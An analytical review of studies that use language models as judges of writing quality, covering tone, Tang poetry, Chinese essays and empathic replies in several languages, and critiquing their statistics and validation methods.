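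"Tone" here is much broader than tact. The rubric for an insightful tone gives credit for complete and accurate information, and even for relevant use of Meta's Reels plugin. In a Danish example that apparently belongs to the tone set, a user asks how to read tiny notes on their wrist during an exam. A reply that refused and offered study tips scored 2, while one that gave advice on reading the notes scored 4, presumably because preachy language counts against a fair tone in the guidelines. A judge could agree with these scores and still be poor at judging tact. Localized tone is closer to what should be used to validate judges of tact.

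Whitehouse and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.84 among the annotators, which is very high for questions of tone. They also report that two annotators' scores for the same reply differed by 2 points or more 20% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that alpha. Those cases alone make the average squared difference at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.20, so the squared difference expected by chance is about 2 × 1.20² = 2.88. The usual alpha for numerical scores could then be at most 1 − 0.8 / 2.88 ≈ 0.72. A different version of alpha might explain the discrepancy.

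The choice of statistic matters. Without any special training, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached an alpha of 0.86 in its best setting, a higher score than people got. Yet it gave the same grade as people to only 44% of the replies, and Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that models without such training judged worse than human annotators. The percentages below are easier to interpret than alpha.

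### Scoring one reply or two

The judges graded the replies one at a time (pointwise) and two at a time (pairwise), giving each reply its own grade from 1 to 5 in both cases. The researchers used these grades to infer which reply was better instead of asking the judge directly. They counted equal grades as a tie and compared the outcome with the human scores. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with a rubric in the prompt.

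| Quality | Right outcome, one reply at a time | Right outcome, both replies together |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 35% | 60% |
| Tone | 56% | 69% |
| Localized tone | 48% | 66% |
| Localized factuality | 26% | 38% |
| All four | 42% | 59% |

All eight judges improved by 10 to 18 percentage points when they saw both replies together. Suppose two refusals deserve a 4 and a 3. A judge that gives most competent replies a 4 will probably give both refusals a 4 if it sees them separately, producing a false tie. If it sees them together, it can notice that the second lacks the first one's apology and mark it down. But breaking ties isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also gave the exact human grade more often when it saw both replies (44% against 38%).

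Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the second reply serves as an anchor for the first. They also tried putting three graded examples in the prompt, one poor, one middling and one good, but these helped much less. With the examples, GPT-4.1 got the right outcome for 44% of pairs, only two points more than without them. A second reply may be more useful because it shows another way to answer the same message.

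Rubrics helped mainly when the judge saw one reply. They raised the share of correct outcomes by an average of 2.5 percentage points when the judge scored a single reply (pointwise judging) and about 1 point when it compared two (pairwise judging). On tone alone, rubrics raised GPT-4.1's share from 49% to 56% with single replies, but only from 68% to 69% with pairs. A company that must score each outgoing email separately therefore has more to gain from a good rubric than a laboratory that compares two models. The company could also show the judge a stock reply beside each email, though the study did not test this.

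### A preference for confident wording

Showing a judge two replies together may also lead it to base its verdict on a difference that shouldn't count. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), a paper from the student workshop of the main computational linguistics conference, reports a case involving hedges such as "I think" and "probably".

One study used 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, each written in a confident and a hedged version. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and its prompt always included the correct answer. In the pairwise test, it had to pick the more correct of two answers or declare a tie.

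| Pair | Confident answer chosen | Hedged answer chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, confident wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the correct verdict was a tie, but the judge gave it only 4 times in 1,280. It could declare ties, and did so for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong. The judge chose between equally correct answers by how confident they were, to about the same extent in all four languages, but confidence did not outweigh factual correctness.

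The judge showed no such bias when it scored the same answers one at a time, accepting 99.8% of the correct confident answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. An earlier pilot had found a gap, with 95% of the confident answers accepted and only 60% of the hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of that gap to awkward Hindi sentences in their test, and the gap disappeared after they rewrote the sentences. Anyone who finds that a judge treats a language unfairly should first ask native speakers whether the test items sound natural.

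The study has no human ratings, and readers might well share the preference for the confident version. From someone who knows the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is a better answer than "I think it's Canberra". The correct answer in the prompt was also short and confident, so the confident version resembled it more.

A hedge does different work in a tactful message. Consider two ways of telling a client about an error:

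您这里算错了。
("You've made a mistake in the calculation here.")

您这里好像算错了。
("There seems to be a mistake in the calculation here.")

The writer of the second sentence may be completely certain, since *hǎoxiàng* ("it seems") is there to spare the client embarrassment. A judge that interpreted it as doubt would prefer the blunter sentence. Datta and Baitalik didn't test Mandarin or tact, so whether current judges make this mistake is an open question, but pairs like this one would be easy to write and check.

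### Mandarin compared with other languages

*MENLO* reports results by language for two untrained judges, Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout, both small or mid-sized models from 2025. Each figure is the share of pairs judged correctly when the judge saw both replies, with all four qualities combined.

| Language variety | Qwen3-4B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (mainland China) | 62% | 64% |
| Chinese (Taiwan) | 85% | 77% |
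| Japanese | 74% | 62% |
| Korean | 63% | 71% |
| German | 52% | 59% |
| US English | 53% | 44% |
| All 47 varieties | 57% | 56% |

Neither judge did best in English, contrary to the usual expectation. But the percentages imply only 30 to 40 test pairs per variety, so each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. The replies also differed between languages, and those in the US English pairs may have been more similar in quality and so harder to tell apart. The table does rule out a general collapse in performance in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It can't show how well either judge assessed tone in Mandarin, because only about ten pairs would test each quality.

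The gap between the mainland Chinese and Taiwanese results may be due to chance rather than dialect or script. When scored on how well it reproduced each of the five grades, Qwen3-4B did slightly better on the mainland set than on the Taiwanese one.

### Training a judge and then relying on it

Whitehouse and colleagues next trained the two small judges on about 4,400 of the scored pairs. Reinforcement learning was the more successful method. The judge wrote out its reasoning, gave two grades and received a reward. Each grade earned 1 point if it matched the human grade and half a point if it was off by one. The judge earned another point for getting the outcome right (win, loss or tie).

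Suppose people graded two replies 4 and 3. A judge that grades them 4 and 4 earns 1 point for the exact grade and 0.5 for the near miss, for a total of 1.5. A judge that grades them 5 and 4 earns 0.5 for each near miss and 1 for putting the replies in the right order, for a total of 2. Without the extra point for the outcome, the false tie would earn more than the correct order. That probably explains why Qwen3-4B's share of right outcomes fell from 58% to 51% in a trial that gave credit for near misses but none for the outcome.

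With the full reward, Llama 4 Scout rose from 56% to 63% and Qwen3-4B from 57% to 60%, putting both slightly ahead of the untrained GPT-4.1. Training helped with fluency and both kinds of tone but not with local facts, which a judge can't learn from a few thousand grades. Qwen3-4B did not improve when trained on English pairs alone, scoring 56%.

The researchers then used the trained Qwen judge to train a writer, another copy of Qwen3-4B. The writer produced eight replies to each prompt and learned to favour the kinds the judge scored higher. People and the trained Llama judge compared the writer's replies with the original model's in ten language varieties.

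| | Score before | Score after | New model better | New model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 70% | 10% |
| People | 3.31 | 3.67 | 56% | 35% |

The writer did improve, but the judge put the gain at 0.86 points and people put it at 0.36. (The paper's introduction gives the difference as 0.6, though its own figures come to 0.5.) The last column is more worrying for a developer, because people thought the new model's reply was worse in about a third of cases, and the judge rated it worse in only a fraction of these.

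Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges favour "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality", a reply with more local colour than a local would use. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it. The Llama judge was also trained on the same human scores as the judge used to train the writer, so it was hardly an independent check. This shared training can't fully explain the gain, however, because scores from GPT-4.1, which had no such training, showed an even larger gain of 1.16 points across all 47 varieties. None of the ten varieties that people checked was Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

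### Chinese fiction and promotional writing

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to test taste alone by removing texts with grammatical errors, factual mistakes or large differences in length. They kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres. Seven native speakers of Mandarin scored the Chinese texts from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 3 meant original and publishable, and a 1 meant formulaic, such as an essay with a subheading at the start of every paragraph. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

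Fourteen models from 2025 then judged which text in each pair was better. On average, they were right 52% of the time in Chinese and 55% in English, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best in Chinese, at about 63%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 42%.

These averages hide a large difference between genres.

| Judge | Chinese fiction | Chinese promotional writing | English promotional writing |
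|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 67% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 80% | 48% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 73% | 36% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 42% | 62% |
| OpenAI o3 | 51% | 28% | 46% |
| Average of all 14 judges | 66% | 38% | 60% |

The Chinese promotional set, which includes advertisements, speeches, social media posts and tutorials, produced the strangest result in the study, and Ying and colleagues hardly discuss it. All fourteen judges scored below 50% on it, most of them by more than chance would explain. Random guessing would have got half the pairs right, so these judges were fairly consistently choosing the text that people liked less.

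One possible reason is that the judges mistook a tidy template for good writing. The Chinese annotators seem to have been particularly hard on formulaic texts. The rejected text in a Chinese pair had a median score of 1, compared with 2 in English, while the preferred text had a median of 3 in both. That wider gap should have made the Chinese pairs easier to judge. To test whether the template misled the judges, one could remove the headings and bullet points from both texts and run the judges again. The result would also matter for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs.

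Other claims in the paper need more caution. Ying and colleagues emphasise that some models' accuracy swings from 18% to 82% between genres. Both figures occur in Chinese poetry, where the percentages imply only eleven pairs, so they represent 2 and 9 correct answers.

The paper also reports a score of 82% for reward models that write out their reasoning, but only one model reached that score, and it did so in English. (A reward model is trained specifically to score text for the training of other models.) The same model got 73% in Chinese, where two similar models got 50% and 63%. Reasoning alone is unlikely to explain its higher scores, because o3 also reasons at length before answering and came last in Chinese. The successful model's training data may matter more.

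### Organisation and rhetorical devices in Chinese essays

Model judges have looked better at ranking school-style essays. In *EssayBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote an essay for each of the same 80 Chinese prompts, divided equally among argument, narrative, description and exposition. Fourteen annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics compared the essays in pairs, with three annotators judging each pair. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.469), about what one would expect for a question of taste.

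The judges scored each essay separately, from 1 to 10, on detailed questions about six qualities, which varied by genre. The qualities were ranked from basic to advanced, and each step up tripled a quality's weight. Gao and colleagues then compared the seven essays' ranking by judge score with their ranking by human votes. The Spearman correlations were as follows.

| Judge | General rubric for Chinese writing | Detailed rubric for the genre |
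|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The detailed rubric helped two of the three judges. DeepSeek-R1's agreement was slightly higher for narrative and description (0.84 for both) than for argument and exposition (about 0.79). The weights made little difference, raising DeepSeek-R1's correlation from 0.80 to 0.82.

The correlation of 0.82 looks close to human partly because some of the comparisons were easy. Two of the seven writers, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, were far weaker than the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored the best essays above the worst ones in 99% of comparisons, but above the middle ones in 79%. GPT-4o scored the best essays above the middle ones only 66% of the time. GPT-4o is nevertheless the judge used for the paper's ranking of 15 models, in which the top three are within 1.2 points of one another on a 100-point scale.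 The ranking can separate good writers from bad ones, but it is weak evidence of which top model writes best.

The introduction to *EssayBench* stresses China's distinct rhetorical traditions, but the test doesn't show whether judges understand them, because it reports agreement on whole essays, not on organisation or any rhetorical device. A judge could reach 0.82 agreement by scoring vocabulary and coherence while missing every allusion. Gao and colleagues concede that their criteria neglect individual words and sentences, where parallelism and four-character idioms would appear. They adapted the criteria from schemes for scoring English essays, but revised them to suit Chinese conventions.

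*MENLO* has a related problem, because its fluency rubric lists ideas expressed "in a roundabout or overly verbose manner" as a sign of major failure and treats bullet points as a strength. The human annotators used the same guidelines as the model judge, so both could give a low score to a Mandarin reply that deliberately left its main point until the end. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would have captured native ways of organising a text better than translated ones.

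None of these three studies isolates culturally specific organisation. To isolate it, a researcher could ask skilled writers for two versions of the same Mandarin essay, one with the thesis at the start and one with it at the end, each adjusted until it reads naturally. Readers would choose the version they prefer for a given purpose, and the model would judge the same pairs. The same design would work for rhetorical devices. A researcher could compare an essay that uses an apt idiom with one that says the same thing plainly and one that forces the idiom in where it doesn't belong. A model that prefers both idiom versions to the plain one is rewarding idioms whether or not they fit.

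### Tang poems that break the rules

Classical Chinese poetry is a useful test because some of its rules are strict. A regulated poem of the Tang dynasty (618–907) has lines of five or seven characters, rhymes at fixed places, and alternates two classes of tone, level and oblique, in set patterns. The classes follow medieval pronunciation, so a reader who knows only modern Mandarin will misjudge some lines. For example, the character 国 (*guó*, "country") has a rising tone in modern Mandarin, which would normally make it level, but it counts as oblique in a Tang poem.

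In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models write about 15,000 poems in the Tang style, then score their own and one another's poems from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters. They gave scholars of classical poetry 50 poems from each of the three models that the other models rated highest (Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma).

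The model judges had rated the three about equally, but the scholars gave Qwen an average of 4.53 and the other two about 3.7. Gemma's poems suited their themes well (4.56) but scored only 1.72 for prosody, against 4.46 for Qwen's. Gemma's poems often broke the rules of the form, and some had English words in the middle of Chinese lines. The model judges didn't mark them down for these faults.

The table shows Spearman correlations between the scholars' scores and the average scores of the model judges.

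| Quality | All 150 poems | Qwen's | DeepSeek's | Gemma's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Theme | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Imagery and structure | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Authentic language | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

All the correlations in the first column are weak, and some of the others mean very little. Qwen's poems averaged 4.96 out of 5 for imagery, so the scholars deducted only two points in total across 50 poems, leaving almost no human ranking for the judges to match. The −0.18 for Gemma's prosody isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and it also rests on small differences because nearly all those poems scored badly. Stronger evidence of disagreement is the gap between the scholars' average of 1.72 and the judges' scores, which indicated few problems.

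Readers notice errors in a poem's form. In *Can AI Write Classical Chinese Poetry like Humans?*, Deng, Yang and Wang (2024) asked 13 people, most of whom had studied classical poetry, how likely it was that each poem had a human author. They rated a human poem above one by the model Yi-34B-Chat about 89% of the time. The figure fell to 70% when the researchers excluded poems with irregular line lengths, so a judge that overlooks form misses one of the main clues people use.

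### Whether the judges share their errors

Ma and colleagues call their result an "echo chamber". They argue that models trained on overlapping data have come to share false standards, so their agreement reinforces errors. If they are right, this undermines the common practice of averaging several judges' scores to get a more trustworthy one.

The practical warning is sound, but the study doesn't establish the explanation. The judges couldn't have reinforced one another because they never saw one another's scores. The six small models might each be unable to check medieval tone patterns, and so all miss the same errors. The study included no larger models, which might not have this weakness.

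The paper's main evidence for an echo chamber counts against one. Ma and colleagues show that the judges favoured different writers, and they treat this as the mark of an echo chamber, but judges with a common standard should have favoured the same writers. Only three of the six models scored their own poems higher than the other models did, and the other three scored them lower. The researchers also point out that the six models' poems were very similar in meaning, but that describes how the models write, not how they judge.

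The experts' scores are also uncertain. The methods section assigns each poem to a single expert, but the results section describes two scholars scoring the sample, and the paper gives no figure for how well experts agree. This hardly matters for prosody, because the rules are largely fixed and the gap between 1.72 and 4.46 is too wide to be explained by one scholar's taste. The uncertainty is a serious problem for imagery, where a correlation of 0.10 could mean that the judges assess imagery poorly or that two scholars would have disagreed just as much.

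Whatever causes shared errors, their effect on a panel of judges is easy to calculate. Suppose *n* judges are equally error-prone and the errors of any two correlate at *r*. The error variance of their average score, as a share of one judge's error variance, is

r + (1 − r) / n

If judges' errors are independent, averaging six judges' scores cuts the error variance to 17% of a single judge's. If the errors correlate at 0.5, six judges cut it only to 58%, and no number of judges will get it below 50%. If all the judges miss broken prosody in the same way, adding more of them doesn't help.

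Rule-based checks do help. A few lines of code would have found the English words, and a program with a dictionary of medieval tones could test most of the metre, much as the rule for Korean verb endings caught errors that judges had missed. Imagery has no such rule, so a new study would need several experts for every poem before anyone could say how far the judges fall short.

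## Testing judgements of empathy

In an English test from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts on empathic communication about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. It was good at recognising questions and advice in a reply, but poor at recognising when a reply dismissed the other person's feelings. Studies of Chinese and Japanese have checked their judges less directly, and some of their conclusions are not fully supported by their data.

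### Three experts and 200 English conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) drew 50 conversations from each of four collections for *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. In each conversation, one person describes a personal problem and another tries to be supportive. Each collection has its own questions for raters, 21 across the four. Some are about things anyone can point to in the text, such as unsolicited advice. Others are about the rater's impression, such as how far a reply would make the person feel "seen".

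Three experts, all authors of the paper, answered the questions. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Crowdworkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions. The three models gave similar ratings, so the main analysis uses Gemini alone.

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts. Crowdworkers reached only 0.33 with the experts. (The paper's discussion says 0.20, but its figures for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.)

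Gemini was probably somewhat worse than an expert, which fits the paper's description of "near-expert reliability". Their scores look about equal, but Gemini had the usual advantage of being compared with a combined rating, here the median of the three experts' ratings. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation here, a fourth expert as good as the other three would reach a kappa of about 0.68 with their combined rating.

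Gemini's prompt explained the theory of empathic communication and included three examples with expert scores, while the experts received only a brief overview. Researchers in this field normally have raters practise together until they agree. Kumar and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.73 for trained raters using the person-centredness scale, compared with a median of 0.55 for their own experts. They therefore treat their expert benchmark as a lower bound. The gap between the experts and the model might be wider with a better-trained panel, though a better prompt might also improve the model's results.

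### Questions, advice and dismissed feelings

The medians hide large differences between questions. The table shows weighted kappas for seven of the 21.

| What the rater had to assess | Experts with one another | Gemini with the experts | Crowdworkers with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
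| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Showing understanding (the only empathy question in its collection) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's feelings | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Questions and advice are easy to see in a text, and both the experts and Gemini assessed them well. Whether a reply communicates understanding is much harder to judge, and Gemini's apparent lead over the experts there probably doesn't reflect better judgement. Two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The median rating mostly follows the two who agreed, so Gemini's agreement of 0.59 with the median shows that it read the question as they did, but not that their reading was better than the third expert's.

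Gemini did worst on dismissive replies. In one conversation, the supporter said "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. Four crowdworkers each read it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging the person to go on, demonstrating understanding, or dismissing emotions.

Dismissive replies may have been rare in the sample, which tends to lower kappa. But the experts rated the same 50 conversations and still reached 0.49, so rarity alone doesn't explain Gemini's 0.17. A company that wanted a judge to catch cold replies to upset customers would be relying on the weakest of the 21 results, and couldn't tell this from the overall median of 0.60.

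Gemini scored low on the only empathy question in one collection, which asks whether a reply shows understanding of the person's feelings. Narrower questions may work better, but this score is weak evidence for that, because Gemini did even worse on the collection's other two questions, about relevance and fluency. The collection's conversations are short and most of the replies are probably fluent and on topic, which leaves little variation for raters to agree about. Some of the 21 questions also overlap, so they are not 21 separate tests. In another collection, eight of the nine questions were so similar (feeling understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and so on) that the experts were largely giving the same rating again.

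### Whether the person felt understood

In one of the four collections, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11).

Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the recipients and the crowdworkers inflated their ratings out of politeness. The crowdworkers did give higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. But someone who is upset may value a clumsy, well-meant reply more than a professor of communication does, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

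Whether expert ratings are a good standard for a judge depends on what the judge is for. A judge that agrees with experts can help train counsellors, because it applies the criteria that counsellors are supposed to learn. But if the aim is for customers to feel understood, an expert panel whose ratings agree with the recipients' at only 0.11 is a doubtful standard, even if a model matches it closely.

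All 200 conversations were in English and between strangers, and the study doesn't compare cultures, so its 0.60 can't be assumed to hold for a Mandarin condolence or a Japanese message to a colleague. Even the components that Gemini judged well might not transfer. Gemini can probably count questions just as easily in Japanese, but a Japanese reader may want fewer of them.

### Three studies of emotional support in Chinese and Japanese

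*EmoStage* (Qi, Takamizo and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of getting models to write better counselling replies in Japanese and Chinese. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' replies to emotional messages in Chinese and English. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional validation, or telling someone that their feelings make sense, in Japanese and English. All three studies used LLM judges, but they differed greatly in how thoroughly they checked those judges against people.

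| | Qi and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the conversations | Japanese and Chinese | Chinese and English | Japanese and English |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named |
| Judge's prompt | Probably Japanese and Chinese (printed in translation) | Printed in English | Printed in English |
| Human raters | Japanese: three professional counsellors. Chinese: six student evaluators, five with psychology training | Three psychological experts | Three native speakers per reply, recruited online |
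| Texts rated by people | 60 Japanese, 50 Chinese | 75 questions | 50 replies in each language |
| Judge's agreement with people | Same order of four systems in Japanese | Kappa 0.64, not split by language | Not reported |

Only the middle column contains a figure comparable with the English 0.60, and it doesn't say how much of the agreement comes from Chinese.

### When a ranking matches

EmoStage has a model work out how a client feels and which stage the counselling has reached before it writes a reply. Qi and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 Swallow, a model adapted to Japanese. They tested four systems on Japanese role-plays by trained counsellors, and the two judges scored the replies from 0 to 5. The average scores were 1.86 for CPsyCounX, a model trained on Chinese counselling dialogues, 3.31 for Swallow on its own, 3.69 for Swallow with EmoStage and 4.83 for GPT-4.1.

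Three professional counsellors then compared pairs of replies to 60 excerpts from the same conversations, and their preferences gave the same ranking of the four systems. The paper presents this as support for using advanced models to evaluate counselling replies.

The match is evidence, since four systems can be ranked in 24 ways and a random ranking would be right only about 4% of the time. But these four were easy to rank. One of CPsyCounX's printed replies is in clumsy, confused Japanese, so a judge could put that model last without any sense of empathy. The top-ranked model is a commercial one far larger than the rest.

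A judge can also rank systems in the same order as people do but disagree with them about individual replies. Suppose people and a judge each compare systems A and B in 60 conversations, and each prefer A's reply in 40. Both then rank A above B. They could agree on all 60 conversations, but the judge might instead prefer A in all 20 conversations where people prefer B. They would then agree on only 20 of the 60, or 33%, which is worse than chance (kappa −0.5).

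Qi and colleagues also rely on much finer distinctions. Removing the step that infers the client's feelings lowered the average score from 3.69 to 3.24, while removing the step that identifies the counselling stage lowered it only to 3.43. They conclude that inferring feelings matters more. That may be true, but no counsellor rated these two versions, and a judge that can tell a weak model from GPT-4.1 may not be able to detect a difference of 0.19 between two versions of one system.

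The prompt may also have biased the judges. As printed, it labels the replies as coming from the base model, EmoStage and others, in that order. If the judges saw those labels, they knew which reply came from the method under test, and that reply always appeared in the same position. GPT-4.1 was both a judge and one of the models being judged. The counsellors also ranked it first, so self-preference doesn't explain its rank, though it may have widened its lead.

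The Chinese half of the study is weaker evidence about judges. GPT-4 generated the conversations, and only one of the six raters had finished a master's degree in psychology. The raters and the judges both ranked EmoStage above the other four systems, but the paper doesn't claim that the rest of the order matched.

Some developers of counselling models need judges to be right about individual texts. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *PsychAgent* (2026), a model produces several versions of a counselling session and an LLM judge scores them. The model then trains on the highest-scoring version and keeps only that one in memory for the next session. For *Beyond Empathy* (Hu, Si and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek discarded synthetic counselling dialogues whose reasoning was incomplete or didn't match the reply. In both cases the judge chooses between texts by the same model, which are likely to differ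 only slightly. A validation for this purpose should use such texts and report agreement on each one.

### When a judge is called stable

Lv and colleagues chose their judge more carefully. They had seven models compare replies on five qualities, then calculated each model's agreement with three psychological experts, measured by kappa. GPT-5 had the highest overall kappa, but they chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing its "superior stability".

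| Quality | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out feelings | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Matching the user's mood | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Empathetic understanding | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Helping the user cope | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Natural expression | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.61 |

"Stability" here is the standard deviation of a model's five kappas divided by their average. It measures how evenly the model agrees with experts across the five qualities, not whether it gives the same verdict twice. Gemini had the lowest value, 0.10, while GPT-5's figures give 0.21.

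Stability across qualities is a poor reason to choose a judge, because a model with a kappa of only 0.20 for every quality would have a perfect stability score of 0. If Gemini's kappa for drawing out feelings rose from 0.66 to GPT-5's 0.82 and nothing else changed, Gemini would be a better judge, but its score would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 and it would count as less stable. On matching the user's mood, Gemini agreed with the experts less than any of the other six models did.

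Repeatability alone would not have been a sufficient reason either.

A better argument for Gemini, from the same table, is that it was clearly the best judge of natural expression, on which every other model did badly. Lv and colleagues say they gave this quality priority. They wanted a judge that would mark down replies that are correct but formulaic. Someone who shares that aim could use Gemini for natural expression and GPT-5 for the other four qualities. The test was also small. If the 75 questions were divided equally, each quality had only 15, and several of the gaps in the table could easily be due to chance.

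The study's main results depend on the choice of judge. With Gemini as judge, GPT-5's replies ranked last of nine models in Chinese and eighth in English, although GPT-5 was among the best at identifying emotions. The paper attributes this to GPT-5's tendency to offer lists of possible solutions instead of responding to the user. But the rubrics also penalise long replies, so the low ratings may partly reflect length. Repeating the comparison with GPT-5 as judge would show how much the rankings depend on using Gemini. Gemini did not obviously favour its own replies, which it ranked third in Chinese and seventh in English.

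The rubric for empathetic understanding marks down phrases such as "I understand how you feel" as templates. That makes sense for a chatbot that says the same thing to everybody. But applying it literally to the condolence for Ms Lin's father could penalise *jié'āi*, as the translated English rubric did.

A judge of empathy must also recognise what the user feels, and the same study tested this by hiding emotions in short dialogues. In one, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Experts labelled his emotion as aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. A judge that made this mistake would probably prefer a reply that consoles him to one that recognises his annoyance.

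Gemini identified the hidden emotion in 57% of the Chinese items and 38% of the English ones. It had to choose from 62 labels, many of them close in meaning, so some of its wrong answers were surely reasonable. More surprisingly, all nine models did worse in English, including the American ones. The most likely cause is the test itself, because the researchers had selected the emotion labels partly for their relevance to Chinese. The scores are therefore not good evidence that Gemini understands English speakers' feelings less well than Chinese speakers'.

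### Recognising validation in English and Japanese

Pang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about judging, although they collected it for another purpose. They needed to know which of about 100,000 replies validated the user's feelings, so they trained a classifier to label most of them. To check the labels, they had three native speakers of English judge 100 replies and three native speakers of Japanese judge another 100. The average kappa between speakers was 0.73 in English and 0.77 in Japanese, so Japanese speakers can agree about this quality. The speakers' judgements matched the classifier's labels 85% of the time.

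Two small language models were much worse at telling validating replies from non-validating ones in the same set of 200. The reported rates imply that GPT-4.1 nano wrongly accepted as validating about 25 of the 100 replies that the classifier had labelled as not validating. When the prompt included examples of both kinds, it accepted about 57. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 74 without examples and 86 with them. These were the smallest or nearly the smallest models in their families, and the figures combine both languages, so they don't show how a strong model would judge Japanese. Adding examples can make a judge more lenient, as it did for both models here, so the effect of examples is worth checking.

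People agreed less (kappa 0.45) about whether a message called for validation. Without examples, Llama answered yes for about 97% of the messages labelled as needing validation and 96% of those labelled as not needing it. The pattern was nearly the same in English and Japanese.

Rubrics for empathy tend to leave out whether a message calls for empathy. A judge asked only how well a reply validates the user's feelings will give full marks to a sympathetic paragraph written in reply to a question about opening hours. The rubric should first have the judge decide whether the message expresses a feeling that needs a response, and the test set should include messages that don't.

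### When Japanese replies score lower

In the last part of their study, Pang and colleagues had the same two small models write validating replies and used an LLM judge to score them. The highest scores were around 7. The table shows the results for one criterion, "acknowledges feelings".

| Writer | Instructions | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Task only | 5.34 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With examples | 6.05 | 4.37 |
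| GPT-4.1 nano | Task only | 5.95 | 5.49 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | With examples | 5.68 | 5.61 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | With step-by-step reasoning | 5.97 | 5.72 |

The Japanese replies scored lower in every row. Pang and colleagues blame the dominance of English in training and evaluation, along with differences such as the indirectness of Japanese. They conclude that the models' emotional responses remain limited, especially outside English.

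But the rubric defines the criterion as "names or mirrors the user's feelings", and a considerate Japanese reply may do neither in so many words. Consider a constructed case in which someone writes that she has failed an exam:

あんなに頑張っていたのに……
("And after you'd worked so hard...")

悲しい気持ちなんですね。
("So you're feeling sad.")

The first reply ends mid-sentence with *noni* ("even though"), which conveys that the result is unfair and that the writer shares the disappointment. The reply contains no emotion word, so a judge that applied the rubric literally would give it a low score. The second reply names the feeling and would score highly, although many Japanese readers would probably find it stiff, like a line from a counselling manual.

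English has the same problem to some degree. In one of the study's examples, a user said they were afraid of getting trampled. A person answered, "Me too, that would be terrible." GPT-4.1 nano answered, "That makes sense, it's understandable to feel worried about that." The model's reply is more explicit about the feeling, but the human one sounds more like a friend. People rated 100 replies and scored those written by humans higher than either model's for naturalness and for making the user feel validated.

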